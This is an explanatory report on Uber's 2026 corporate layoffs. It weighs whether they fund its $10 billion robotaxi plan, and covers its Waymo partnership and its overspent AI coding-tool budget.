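# Uber's 2026 corporate job cuts and its spending on self-driving cars

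## Uber's business, its workforce and the cuts of 2020

Uber Technologies is an American company whose apps match passengers with drivers, diners with restaurants and couriers, and businesses that ship goods with truckers. On 2 September 2026 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told employees in a memo, *Building a simpler, faster Uber* (2026), that the company was cutting its staff by about 10%. Four weeks earlier, he had told investors in Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that it expected to commit more than $10 billion to self-driving cars over the coming years. In October, Fiano's *Uber Offers Early Indicator of the AI Effect* (2026), published in the magazine Global Finance, linked the cuts to this spending and argued that the loss of about 3,300 corporate jobs hints at how companies could finance automation. Khosrowshahi said he was making the cuts because the organisation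 had too many layers, and Axios noted in *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* that Uber did not cite AI.

Most people who work through Uber's apps are not on its payroll, which affects whether layoffs could pay for robotaxis.

### How Uber earns its money

Uber was founded in 2009 and operates in more than 70 countries. At the end of 2025 it had 202 million monthly users and handled more than 40 million trips a day, according to Khosrowshahi (2026), in *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks*. Uber's annual report for 2025, the *Form 10-K*, divides the business into Mobility (mainly rides), Delivery (restaurant meals through Uber Eats, plus groceries and other shopping) and Freight (a marketplace for trucking). In the last quarter of 2025, Mobility brought in $8.2 billion of revenue, Delivery $4.9 billion and Freight $1.3 billion (Uber, 2026). Adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating profit that leaves out depreciation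 and several other costs, was $2.2 billion for Mobility and $1.0 billion for Delivery, while Freight broke even.

Uber earns a service fee on each ride. In some markets the fee is a fixed percentage of the fare, according to *Revenue Recognition*, a note to Uber's 2025 accounts. In others, the passenger accepts a price in advance, Uber pays the driver for the actual time and distance driven, and the fee is the difference, so it varies from trip to trip.

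On a delivery order, the restaurant usually pays Uber a fixed percentage of the meal's price, and Uber also keeps the difference between the delivery charge and the courier's pay. In its Freight business, Uber charges companies to move their goods, hires trucking firms to do it, and keeps the difference. Restaurants and brands also pay for prominent places in the apps, and by mid-2026 this advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

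Uber calculated an example fare for its San Francisco drivers in *Upcoming changes to the driver app*. The example was a 10-mile, 20-minute trip on UberX, the company's standard service, with a 25% service fee.

| Part of the fare | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base charge | $2.20 |
| Time (20 minutes at $0.39) | $7.80 |
| Distance (10 miles at $0.91) | $9.10 |
| Passenger's fare, before taxes, tolls and surcharges | $19.10 |
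| Uber's service fee | $4.78 |
| Driver's earnings | $14.33 |

The last two amounts add up to a cent too much because Uber rounded them. The $19.10 counts towards gross bookings, which is everything customers pay through Uber except tips. If the passenger also paid $2 in tolls and taxes, gross bookings would rise to $21.10, but neither the driver nor Uber would be better off. A $3 tip would go to the driver and would not change gross bookings.

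Uber's revenue from this trip is $4.78 if Uber counts as an agent that introduces a passenger to a driver. In markets where Uber is responsible for providing the ride, it must count the full $19.10 as revenue under accounting rules and the driver's $14.33 as a cost, which leaves it with the same $4.78. A change of business model in the UK meant that driver payments there were deducted from revenue instead of counted as a cost, which reduced Uber's revenue by $1.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Balaji Krishnamurthy, the chief financial officer, told investors that the change had "no impact on underlying economics". Gross bookings are therefore a steadier guide than revenue to how much business Uber does.

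In that quarter, gross bookings were $58.0 billion, revenue was $14.2 billion, and drivers and couriers earned over $25 billion. These totals can't be divided as neatly as the San Francisco fare, because the $58.0 billion also covers meals, groceries, trucking and taxes, and Uber's revenue from Freight includes money it passes on to truckers.

How much Uber keeps from a typical ride is disputed. The company says its average US fee is around 20%, and its *Service fee* page defines that fee as what is left of the passenger's payment after driver earnings, insurance, tips, tolls and certain taxes and charges. *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), published by The Markup, describes two trips from one driver's records. The driver received $14 and Uber $13 from a $30 trip, and the driver received $6 and Uber $9 from a shorter airport trip costing $22. Uber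 replied that these trips were not necessarily representative, and two receipts from one driver cannot establish an average. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), by the advocacy group Drivers Union, put the average amount Uber retained per trip in Seattle at $4.69 in 2019 and $13.06 in 2024. Insurance probably explains part of the disagreement, because Uber excludes it from its fee and says on its pricing page that it has become much more expensive in the US.

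### Who works for Uber

Uber had about 34,000 corporate employees at the end of 2025 and about 36,600 on 30 June 2026. They include engineers, recruiters, customer-support staff, the operations teams that run each city, and their managers. Uber made its September cuts within this group.

Drivers and couriers are a separate and much larger group. A record 10.2 million of them earned money through Uber in the second quarter of 2026, roughly 280 for every employee. Together they earned $25 billion, or about $2,450 each over the three months. That average includes people who drive a few hours a week and people in countries where pay is low.

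Uber mostly treats drivers and couriers as independent contractors, who decide when to log on and lack most of the protections employees have. It has fought hard to keep this arrangement. In November 2020, California voters passed Proposition 22, a measure Uber supported, which let the company keep classifying its drivers as contractors but gave them new benefits, including a guaranteed minimum hourly wage. Abril (2020), in *3 key takeaways from Uber’s latest pandemic-impacted quarter*, reported that Uber expected these benefits to raise its costs by about 5% and planned to pass much of the increase on to customers. Making the drivers employees would have cost Uber far more.

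The legal status of drivers differs from place to place. Several Swiss administrative bodies have classified drivers or couriers as Uber's employees for social security or labour purposes. Uber is contesting those decisions, according to *Note 14*, the legal section of its 2025 accounts. British Columbia and Ontario have laws that guarantee drivers minimum earnings but leave them as contractors. In its annual report, Uber lists reclassification first in its summary of business risks.

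Driver pay is separate from the corporate payroll for a practical reason as well as a legal one. The driver's $14.33 comes out of a passenger's payment for a particular trip, and if nobody books the trip, Uber generally owes the driver nothing. It owes recruiters and engineers their salaries regardless of bookings. Cutting 3,300 corporate jobs therefore saves Uber salaries, benefits and perhaps some office space, but doesn't change the drivers' share of fares. A robotaxi replaces the driver's share with the costs of the vehicle, its software and its upkeep, and doesn't affect corporate salaries. Because the cars would do the work of drivers rather than of the staff being laid off, any link between the layoffs and the robotaxis has to be through Uber's general funds.

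### Three explanations of a job cut

One possible link between AI and layoffs is *substitution*, where a company cuts a job because AI now does the work. The payments company Block, for example, cut roughly 4,000 jobs in February 2026, nearly 40% of its workforce. Moneywise ranked this among the largest layoffs attributed to AI.

In *reallocation*, a company cuts jobs to spend the money elsewhere, for instance on data centres or autonomous vehicles, whether or not AI can do those jobs. HRD pointed out in *Uber slashes 10% of workforce to flatten management ranks* that Meta cut 10% of its workforce in May 2026 while committing billions of dollars to AI infrastructure. Fiano interprets Uber's cuts as reallocation too.

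The third explanation is *reorganisation*, in which a company cuts jobs because it judges its structure wasteful, with no new technology required. When Uber cut nearly a quarter of its human resources division in June 2026, Jill Hazelbaker, the executive in charge, wrote of "overlapping responsibilities, unclear ownership", as quoted in The Next Web's *Uber cuts nearly a quarter of its HR division*.

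A single layoff can have more than one of these causes. A company might remove a layer of managers because they slow decisions down, use software to handle some of their paperwork, and spend the savings on cars. In his September memo, Khosrowshahi combines two of the explanations by presenting the cuts as a way to reduce complexity and promising to reinvest the savings. The causes have different implications. If the cause was substitution, software should now be doing the work. If it was reallocation in the strong sense, where layoffs *fund* something, the company would have spent less on that thing, or spent it later, without them. If it was reorganisation, the cuts would have been worth making even with nothing new to spend the money on. Company statements are only modest evidence of the cause, since executives have reasons to emphasise AI to investors and downplay it to staff.

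None of the three covers a plain loss of customers, which was the main cause of Uber's last layoffs on this scale.

### The layoffs of May 2020

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, Uber had 26,900 employees, according to Axios' *Uber to lay off 14% of workforce* (2020). It lost $8.5 billion in 2019. Then lockdowns kept people at home, and in April 2020 its rides business fell by 80%. Food delivery grew quickly but could not make up the difference, and it was also losing money.

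Uber announced the first round of cuts on 6 May. It eliminated 3,700 jobs, or 14% of its staff, mostly in customer support and recruiting. Both departments had less work because of "lower trip volumes in its Rides segment" and a hiring freeze, the reasons Uber gave in a regulatory filing quoted by PYMNTS in *Uber Looks For New Roads To Revenue As Layoffs Hit*. The company also closed 40% of its more than 450 driver centres, where new drivers signed up and learned to use the app, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Uber is reducing its workforce by 14% and signals more cuts* (2020). Khosrowshahi gave up his $1 million base salary for the rest of the year. Uber put the cost of this round at about $20 million, including severance, according to the restructuring database kept by Eurofound, an EU agency.

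In a second round on 18 May, Uber cut another 3,000 jobs and said it would close or merge nearly 40 offices. Abril (2020) reported in *Uber’s new plan* that the two rounds together removed 6,700 jobs, about a quarter of the workforce, and that Uber expected the measures to help save $1 billion a year. That is about $150,000 for each job, but the saving in pay alone was presumably smaller, because the total would also include savings from closed offices and abandoned projects.

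Those projects included AI Labs, a research group that Uber had set up in 2016, and an in-house incubator for new ventures. Khosrowshahi told staff that Uber would "refocus our efforts on our core", meaning rides and deliveries. James Cordwell, an analyst at Atlantic Equities, thought the pandemic had given Uber a further reason to make cuts that it arguably already needed but had avoided. On that view, the second round of cuts was partly a reorganisation.

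In 2020 Uber cut staff and long-range technology research at the same time because it was short of money, not to pay for automation. Its self-driving unit escaped the May cuts, although it had lost $499 million in 2019 before certain expenses. Tom White, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, named the unit as a likely place to look for further savings, and Uber agreed to sell it that December. When Uber announced layoffs in September 2026, by contrast, it had generated more than $10 billion of free cash flow over the previous twelve months.

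Uber had about 20,200 employees after the 2020 cuts (26,900 minus 6,700). By the end of 2025 it had about 34,000, two-thirds more than after the cuts and a quarter more than before the pandemic. It had about 12,000 when Khosrowshahi arrived in 2017, according to *Uber will lay off more than 3000 staffers* (Nusca, 2026). Some of the later growth probably came from acquisitions, such as the freight business Transplace. Revenue grew faster than staff numbers. Khosrowshahi wrote in September 2026 that it had nearly tripled in a little over five years.

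Uber then added about 2,600 more employees in the first half of 2026. If all 3,300 departures came off the June total of 36,600, Uber would have about 33,300 employees, only slightly fewer than at the start of the year.

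## From selling its self-driving unit to a $10 billion robotaxi plan, 2020 to August 2026

Uber set up its self-driving unit in Pittsburgh in 2015 with dozens of researchers from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre, and later called it the Advanced Technologies Group. Uber spared the unit from its May 2020 layoffs but sold it later that year. Fortune's September 2026 article on Uber's layoffs mistakenly dates the unit's founding to 2020.

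### Why Uber built the unit and sold it

Most of a fare goes to the driver, so a company that could replace drivers for less money could lower its fares or keep more of each one. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive at the time, made this argument publicly in 2014. He also saw a threat from Google, which had been working on self-driving cars since 2009 and might one day offer cheaper rides than Uber could with human drivers.

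Uber spent $457 million in 2018 alone on research for the unit and some other experimental projects, according to the prospectus for its 2019 stock-market listing. In 2016 it had bought Otto, a self-driving truck company led by a former Google engineer. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, sued Uber the next year over stolen trade secrets. In February 2018 Uber settled with Waymo, which later became its partner, for $245 million (Fortune, 2025). A month after the settlement, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the backup driver had been looking at a phone, and they also faulted Uber's safety procedures.

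In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up developing self-driving trucks and cars. Uber gave Aurora the unit and $400 million, and received about 26% of Aurora's shares and no cash.

Money probably mattered more in the sale than the crash, which is often cited as a reason. Uber resumed testing on public roads in late 2018 and kept the unit for two more years. When it sold the unit, the pandemic was still holding down its rides business, and Khosrowshahi had told investors to expect a profit, before certain costs, by the end of 2021. The unit was losing about half a billion dollars a year and had no product to sell, which made that target much harder to reach.

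### How the partnership model works

Since the sale, Uber has relied on other companies for the sensors and software that replace the driver. Uber finds the passengers, sets the price and assigns a car to each trip. In some cities it also looks after the cars.

Khosrowshahi's pitch to these companies is that their robotaxis can stay busy all week if human drivers on the same network cover the peaks. A city needs many more cars on a Friday night than on a Tuesday morning, so a company relying only on its own robotaxis would either leave many of them idle on Tuesday or turn passengers away on Friday. Khosrowshahi called this mix of robotaxis and drivers a "hybrid network" at a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported.

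Uber had 18 robotaxi partnerships by June 2025 and more than 30 partners by May 2026. It needs several because partners can drop out. In 2024 it agreed to offer cars from Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, but General Motors gave up on robotaxis before Uber and Cruise had named a city, according to Fortune (2025).

When a passenger in Austin, Texas, requests an UberX, the app may offer a Waymo, which comes only if the passenger accepts it, as Uber explains in *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026). Waymo owns the car and is responsible for how it drives. Uber chooses the car's trips and works with a fleet company called Avomo to clean, charge and repair it. The passenger pays Uber, which pays Waymo.

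Uber and Waymo have not published how they divide fares, which determines who loses money when a car gets too few trips. Suppose every trip left $14.33 after Uber's fee, as in the San Francisco example. A car would bring in $358 for its owner on a day with 25 trips and $215 on a day with 15. If Waymo receives a share of each fare, it bears that shortfall. If Uber had instead promised Waymo a fixed $300 a day for each car, Waymo's income would be predictable, but Uber would take on the risk, gaining $58 on the busy day and losing $85 on the quiet one.

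Uber's deal with Lucid and Nuro exposes it to more of this risk. Lucid is an American maker of electric cars, and Nuro is a Californian developer of self-driving software. In July 2025 the three companies announced that Uber would put at least 20,000 Lucid cars with Nuro's system on its network over six years and invest in both companies, including $300 million in Lucid. Uber or its fleet partners will own the cars, so they, rather than Lucid, will bear the loss if too few people book rides.

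| | Human driver | Waymo on Uber in Austin | Lucid car with Nuro's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the car | Usually the driver | Waymo | Uber or a fleet partner |
| Who or what drives | The driver | Waymo's system | Nuro's system |
| Cleaning, charging and repairs | The driver | Uber and Avomo | Uber or a fleet partner |
| Pricing and choice of trips | Uber | Uber | Uber |
| Who loses if the car is idle | The driver | Waymo, unless Uber guarantees a payment | Uber or the fleet partner |

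Uber needs almost no capital for rides with human drivers, because the drivers provide their own cars and bear the loss when demand is low. With a robotaxi, someone else has to provide the car and bear that loss. Uber could leave this to its partners, but many are young companies that have never run a taxi fleet.

In February 2026 Uber grouped its services for these companies under the name Uber Autonomous Solutions. The services cover the parts of a robotaxi business other than the driving system. In his August remarks Khosrowshahi listed several, including dispatch, fleet operations, charging, financing, insurance and dealings with regulators. These services let a developer with good software but no depots start work in a new city without first building an organisation there.

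Uber also returned to collecting driving data. A new team, AV Labs, is sending out hundreds of cars with robotaxi-grade sensors to record the situations that ride-hailing cars encounter. Khosrowshahi argues that self-driving companies are replacing hand-written rules with models that learn from large amounts of driving data, and that one shared dataset is cheaper than a separate one for each partner. He said AV Labs is not an attempt to rebuild the self-driving system Uber sold.

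### Waymo as partner and competitor

In May 2023, five years after the settlement, Waymo agreed to also offer some of its cars through Uber in the Phoenix area, where it had been carrying paying passengers since 2020. *Waymo, Uber set aside past rift to team up on self-driving taxis* (Liedtke, 2023) contrasts the deal with the companies' earlier dispute. Rides began that October across the 225 square miles that Waymo then served there, according to its announcement (Waymo, 2023).

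The Phoenix service was small. Uber told reporters that it had reached "just over a dozen vehicles", while Waymo put the number of trips in the hundreds of thousands (Quartz, 2026). These figures are consistent, since a dozen cars each making 25 trips a day would complete about 280,000 trips in the 31 months that the service ran. It ended in May 2026 when the contract expired, and Waymo moved the cars back to its own app. Phoenix had been the only city where passengers could book a Waymo through either company (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*).

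In Austin and Atlanta, passengers can book a Waymo only through Uber. The companies announced the arrangement in September 2024 and started service in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta that June. By mid-2026 Uber was offering hundreds of Waymo cars in the two cities. Waymo meanwhile opened in six more cities besides San Francisco and Los Angeles with its own app and without Uber, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*.

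On 24 July 2026 Uber confirmed that Waymo plans to end Uber's exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta by also taking bookings through its own app from January 2028. The existing cars are to stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the contract runs out, and as of July Waymo had not decided whether to leave Uber altogether. When exclusivity ends, Uber will also be free to bring other robotaxi companies into both cities, as Popa (2026) pointed out in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*.

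Uber's relationship with Waymo had been deteriorating for months. Waymo complained about dirty cars and routing, according to a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources and summarised in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* (Vimal, 2026). Uber complained about poor financial terms, too few cars from Waymo, and cars becoming unavailable in bad weather. In December 2025, Uber contacted Waymo about its cars driving past stopped school buses in Austin.

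Some of these quarrels come from how the companies divided the work. In May 2026 dozens of Waymo cars blocked a cul-de-sac in Atlanta. The cars and the driving system belonged to Waymo, but the Financial Times's sources blamed Uber for sending them there. Residents would presumably have blamed the company whose name was on the cars. Waymo also has less control over the customer's experience when a ride is booked through Uber, and its co-chief executive called that experience a "crapshoot" in November, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026).

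The companies had also backed different approaches to robotaxi law. Uber wants rules under which human drivers and robotaxis share a network, which would suit its business, and it denies trying to slow the technology down. But on the August call, Khosrowshahi also cited real problems that lawmakers had raised, including cars that got in the way of emergency vehicles or malfunctioned when a power cut put out the traffic lights.

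Investors' larger worry was that Waymo might not need Uber at all. A robotaxi company gives up part of each fare when it uses Uber, so Uber has to bring it enough additional trips to make up for that. At $19.10 a fare, a Waymo car that made 20 trips a day through Waymo's own app would collect $382. If Uber kept 25% of each fare, the car would need about 27 trips through Uber to collect the same amount. The actual fee is unknown, and Waymo's app has its own costs, such as marketing and customer support. But the more people use that app, the fewer idle hours Waymo's cars have for Uber to fill, and the weaker Uber's position when the contract comes up for renewal.

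Investors probably saw it this way. Uber's shares fell by more than 4% on 24 July, on news that was almost entirely about Waymo. They had also tended to fall when Waymo announced that it would expand to a new city without Uber.

### What Uber committed to on 5 August 2026

Less than two weeks later, Khosrowshahi announced the plan to commit more than $10 billion but gave no end date or annual amounts. Krishnamurthy told analysts on that day's call that Uber had already announced most of these investments over the past year or so (FactSet transcript, *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). Uber had therefore chosen most of them before it announced the September layoffs.

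Part of the money buys shares in companies that develop self-driving systems. Krishnamurthy said these investments usually come with "clear milestones", which normally means the investor pays in instalments as the company reaches agreed targets. In exchange, Uber learns what its partners are planning and gets early access to their cars. He added that the partners had raised $2.50 from other investors for every dollar Uber put in. Some of those investors might have invested without Uber.

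Another part of the spending pays for depots and the operations that keep the cars running. Uber could reuse some of this if a partner left, since a charging depot can serve more than one make of car.

The rest is what Khosrowshahi called "vehicle offtake commitments", which are promises to buy vehicles before carmakers have produced them. A carmaker has to redesign a model and prepare a production line before it can deliver any robotaxis, and a large advance order makes that work easier to justify and finance.

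The contract determines how firmly such a promise binds the buyer. The strictest form is take-or-pay, in which the buyer pays for the agreed quantity whether or not it takes the goods. Suppose Uber ordered 10,000 cars at $75,000 each and later needed only 6,000. If it could cancel the other 4,000, it would pay $450 million. Under a full take-or-pay contract, it would pay $750 million, including $300 million for cars it didn't need.

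It is unclear whether Uber has signed contracts of this kind. Dolphin Research's *UBER (Trans)* (2026), an investor site's summary of the call, reports that Krishnamurthy spoke of "take-or-pay" commitments. The FactSet transcript marks the words at that point as inaudible. Another transcript, AllMind's *Q2 2026 Uber Technologies Inc Earnings Call* (2026), has "off-take commitments", which matches Khosrowshahi's written remarks, so "take-or-pay" is probably Dolphin Research's interpretation. Khosrowshahi did say that Lucid's order came with "guaranteed volume", so at least that order appears hard to cancel.

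Uber did not break down the $10 billion into shares, fleets and purchases. Khosrowshahi expected a Lucid robotaxi to cost between $70,000 and $80,000, so 20,000 of them would cost $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion.

Khosrowshahi wrote that partners had committed about 120,000 vehicles to Uber's network over the coming years. Dolphin Research's summary calls this a "procurement", as if Uber had ordered the cars itself. At Lucid's price, that many cars would cost between $8.4 billion and $9.6 billion, leaving very little of the $10 billion for shares and depots. Some other models will be cheaper, but it still seems unlikely that Uber means to buy the whole fleet with its own money. Partners, fleet companies and outside investors will presumably own many of the cars.

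Uber has been expecting those outside investors since at least August 2025, when Khosrowshahi predicted "plenty of financing" from third parties once Uber had shown how much a robotaxi could earn in a day, as Kumaresan (2025) reported in *Uber CEO Hints At More Robotaxi Partnerships And Strong Investor Demand*. A year later, Krishnamurthy said Uber was "very, very actively" working with financial firms to find suitable arrangements. If the firms invest less than Uber hopes, Uber will have to spend more itself or accept a smaller fleet.

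Robotaxis were available on Uber in seven cities in August 2026, and Khosrowshahi wrote that the company was on track for "as many as 15" by the end of the year. Uber had set that target by May, according to MarketBeat (2026). Some reports incorrectly described 15 as a minimum. On the call, Khosrowshahi gave the figure as 15, without "as many as", but he listed launches in only five places, the San Francisco Bay Area, Las Vegas, London, Tokyo and Zagreb, which would bring the total to 12. Beyond those, he said only that there were "potentially more".

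The target also counts cities where a person still sits behind the wheel. In London, Uber and the British company Wayve obtained licences for a one-year trial of up to 15 cars, each with a safety driver who can take over, according to The Next Web's *Uber says it’s building “the world’s largest platform for autonomous vehicles”*. London can therefore count towards the target before Uber saves any money on drivers there.

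Uber's later goals depend even more on other companies. Khosrowshahi expected cars with technology from the chipmaker Nvidia to be in Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027 and in 28 cities by 2028. He also expected robotaxis from the carmaker Rivian to join Uber's network in 2028.

The firmest parts of the plan are the money Uber has already invested and the orders it cannot cancel, but those orders still depend on carmakers being able to deliver. When an analyst asked about Lucid, which had a new chief executive and was cutting costs, Khosrowshahi said he was confident and cited the backing of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The fund's money makes a collapse at Lucid less likely. However, the fund is also a large shareholder in Uber, with a representative on Uber's board, and it stands to gain on both sides of the deal. Its backing of Lucid is therefore not an independent judgement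 of whether the order is good for Uber.

### The case for the plan and investors' doubts

Khosrowshahi bases his case on a comparison with AI models. Several companies now make competitive models and customers choose among them, he argued, although many people expected one model to dominate a few years ago. If self-driving systems develop in the same way, no single supplier will be able to dictate terms, and the company that brings passengers to all of them will be valuable. Unlike AI models, robotaxis also need depots and permits in every city, and Uber already has people in most of the places where they might operate.

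The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but much depends on how quickly the others catch up with Waymo. If Waymo stays well ahead in the largest cities, passengers there may install its app instead of using Uber's. Even if there are several good suppliers, each could follow Waymo and sell directly to passengers. Khosrowshahi expects some to sell both directly and through Uber, as hotels take bookings on their own websites and through travel sites.

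There is some evidence that Uber's network keeps cars busy. Khosrowshahi said on the call that robotaxis on Uber often make between the mid-20s and low 30s of trips a day. He did not give a comparable figure for Waymo's own app. A robotaxi company would need that figure to decide whether Uber's fee is worth paying.

Uber also said that in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, where it already competes with Waymo, its market share was higher than a year earlier and its trips were growing faster than in the previous quarter. This is good evidence that robotaxis had not yet driven Uber's customers away, but weaker evidence that Uber can compete with them without cutting prices, because Los Angeles and San Francisco were among the US markets where it had used savings on insurance to cut prices the most. Phoenix, which is outside California, is a better test of that. Khosrowshahi did not explain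 whether he included Waymo's trips when measuring market share. If he didn't, Uber could gain share from Lyft while both lost passengers to Waymo.

Uber may have time to adjust, because robotaxi companies have mostly started in large cities, and Krishnamurthy said the 20 largest US cities bring in only 30% of Uber's US gross bookings and 25% of its US profits. The plan is small relative to Uber's current business. If all 120,000 vehicles were in service and each made 25 trips a day, they would complete 21 million trips a week, about 7% of the 300 million Uber now handles.

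Uber's shares fell by as much as 6% on 5 August, their worst day in six months. The Next Web noted that Uber's forecasts for bookings and profit had also come in slightly below what analysts wanted, which makes this fall harder to interpret than the one in July. Still, OTP Bank's *Uber*, a note to the Hungarian bank's clients, reported that the stock market had reacted badly to the spending on autonomous vehicles. Investors had the same concern a year earlier, when the shares fell 3.5% after good results. Barron's, as cited in Oninvest's *Uber's strong report was not enough to boost its stock*, attributed that fall to fear of robotaxi competition and the cost to Uber of resisting it.

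An investor who expects Waymo to bypass Uber may want Uber to spend heavily on alternatives, while one who thinks drivers will remain the core of the business for many years may see the same spending as a waste. Uber's original attraction was that it could grow without buying cars, and a fleet loses value every year whether or not people ride in it. When an analyst asked how the $10 billion would affect profit margins, Krishnamurthy said it would affect them as more cars went into service, and that Uber would give a figure closer to the time.

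## AI tools and earlier staff cuts at Uber, to August 2026

While Uber was committing money to self-driving cars, its engineers' use of AI coding tools was costing much more than the company had planned. Uber partly offset this cost by hiring more slowly. It also made two targeted staff cuts before September, in human resources in June and in customer service in July, and linked only the July cut to AI.

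### How Uber overran its AI budget

Uber set its 2026 AI budget in November 2025 and had used it up by April. "The budget I thought I would need is blown away already," Praveen Neppalli Naga, the chief technology officer, told The Information. The size of the budget is not public.

Much of the spending went on Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that spread quickly among Uber's roughly 5,000 engineers. An engineer describes a task, and the tool reads the relevant files, writes code, tests it and fixes errors over many steps. AI companies charge for this work by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) explains that the tool sends the whole conversation to the AI model again at every step, so long tasks become expensive quickly. If a task starts with 20,000 tokens and grows by 5,000 at each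 step, the conversation is 65,000 tokens long by the tenth step, but the model has processed 425,000 tokens in total.

Uber had encouraged heavy use of AI tools, ranking teams on an internal leaderboard by how much they used them, according to Angelo (2026) in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. Krishnamurthy, the chief financial officer, gave another reason on Uber's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in May, saying that the company had underestimated the tools when it set the budget and that new models had come out in December. Uber had since increased the budget.

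By then 95% of Uber's engineers were using AI coding tools every month, and AI agents were writing more than 10% of the company's code on their own, according to Uber's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026). In June The Next Web reported that AI generated close to 70% of Uber's code. The higher figure presumably includes code that engineers wrote by directing a tool step by step.

Neither percentage measures how much more Uber's engineers were achieving. Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said in a podcast interview in May that it was very hard to link the usage figures to, for example, "25% more useful consumer features". The IET, a British engineering institution, reported that he also expected Uber to start weighing the cost of tokens "versus headcount".

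### What the monthly cap would cost

On 2 June, Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber was limiting each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month on each AI coding tool, so an engineer using both Claude Code and Cursor, for example, could spend $3,000. According to the Korean news site DigitalToday, Uber confirmed that $1,500 was the lowest of several tiers.

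At $1,500 a month, one tool costs up to $18,000 a year for each engineer. The table compares this with two illustrative figures for what an engineer costs Uber in a year.

| | One tool | Two tools |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for one engineer | $18,000 | $36,000 |
| Maximum for 1,000 engineers | $18 million | $36 million |
| Engineers the same money would employ at $200,000 each | 90 | 180 |
| Engineers the same money would employ at $100,000 each | 180 | 360 |

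If an engineer costs $200,000, one tool used up to the cap adds 9% to that cost and two tools add 18%. Uber expected to spend about $2 billion on employee stock awards in 2026, or roughly $55,000 per employee, which is more than two tools would cost at the cap.

If all 5,000 engineers reached the limit on one tool, Uber would pay $90 million a year, less than 3% of its 2025 research and development spending of $3.4 billion (Quartz, 2026). Actual spending could be lower, because many engineers will not reach the limit, or higher, because some have permission to exceed it and some agents run unattended.

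On the May call, Khosrowshahi said that slowing recruitment to invest in AI would be well worth it if every employee could get 20%, 30%, 50% or even 100% more done. At a cost of $200,000 per engineer, a 20% gain would be worth $40,000 a year, more than two tools cost at the cap. The spending is therefore well justified if the gains are real, but Macdonald's difficulty was that Uber could not yet connect them to what its customers received.

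Uber's total AI spending had been roughly stable since April, even though the number of weekly requests to AI agents grew 9.4 times between February and August, according to Medisetty. To control costs, Uber gave simpler subtasks to cheaper models and limited how long a conversation could grow before the software shortened it.

Uber also changed how long the AI provider stored a conversation for reuse. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal processing price, and storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price. Reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price. If an engineer takes a 20-minute break, the five-minute copy expires and Uber has to pay to store the text again, for a total of 2.5 times the normal price. With the one-hour copy, it pays 2 times the normal price to store the text and 0.1 to read it, or 2.1 in total. The one-hour option costs more if the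 engineer returns within five minutes, but Uber's engineers often left sessions idle for longer.

With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) presented this as an example of companies finding ways to use more AI without their bills rising sharply. Even so, using up a year's budget in four months means spending at three times the planned rate. If Uber then kept spending at about April's level, it would probably spend at least three times its original budget in 2026.

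### Slower hiring

Uber said it would make room for the extra AI spending by adding fewer staff. When John Colantuoni, an analyst at Jefferies, asked on the May call whether AI was supplementing or replacing existing processes, Khosrowshahi answered that the growing investment in AI "will be offset by slower head count growth". Krishnamurthy said Uber was trading one off against the other. This is reallocation, although it applied to jobs that Uber had not yet created. The evidence for reallocation is stronger here than in either of the staff cuts that followed, because both executives stated the trade-off directly.

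In its written remarks that day, Uber gave a different reason, saying that productivity gains from AI were "allowing us to moderate the pace of hiring". This is closer to substitution, since existing engineers with AI tools would be doing work that Uber would otherwise have hired people to do. In remarks published with Khosrowshahi in August, Krishnamurthy attributed the slower hiring partly to AI and partly to efforts to make the organisation more effective.

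The size of the slowdown is much less clear than Uber's intention to slow hiring. Uber did not publish its original hiring plan, and its workforce still grew by about 2,600 people, or nearly 8%, in the first half of 2026. Some of them may have come with SpotHero, a parking company that Uber finished acquiring in April. In its first-quarter remarks, Uber also mentioned increased investment in technology staff. Uber was advertising more than 800 jobs in early June and more than 500 in late July. The drop could reflect slower hiring or filled vacancies. AI may well have kept Uber from growing as fast as it had planned, but there is no sign that AI had shrunk the workforce by June.

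### The June cut in human resources

On 3 June Uber cut 23% of the positions in People and Places, the division responsible for human resources, recruitment, offices and company culture. Many of the positions were senior. Uber said the cut affected less than 1% of its 34,000 employees, which means fewer than 340 people, so the division must have had fewer than about 1,500.

Jill Hazelbaker had taken charge of the division only three weeks earlier, when Uber promoted her to president after its chief people officer left. In a memo to the affected teams, she wrote that parts of the organisation had become too complex and fragmented as Uber grew. She also criticised overlapping responsibilities and thought some teams worked too far from the businesses they were supposed to support. Uber also told the division's remote employees to start coming to an office three days a week.

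A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the cuts were unrelated to AI. Reorganisation is the best explanation. The number of senior roles cut fits it, since removing managers is a direct way to simplify a division with unclear responsibilities. The evidence for this explanation is moderate because the stated reasons come from the executives who ordered the cuts.

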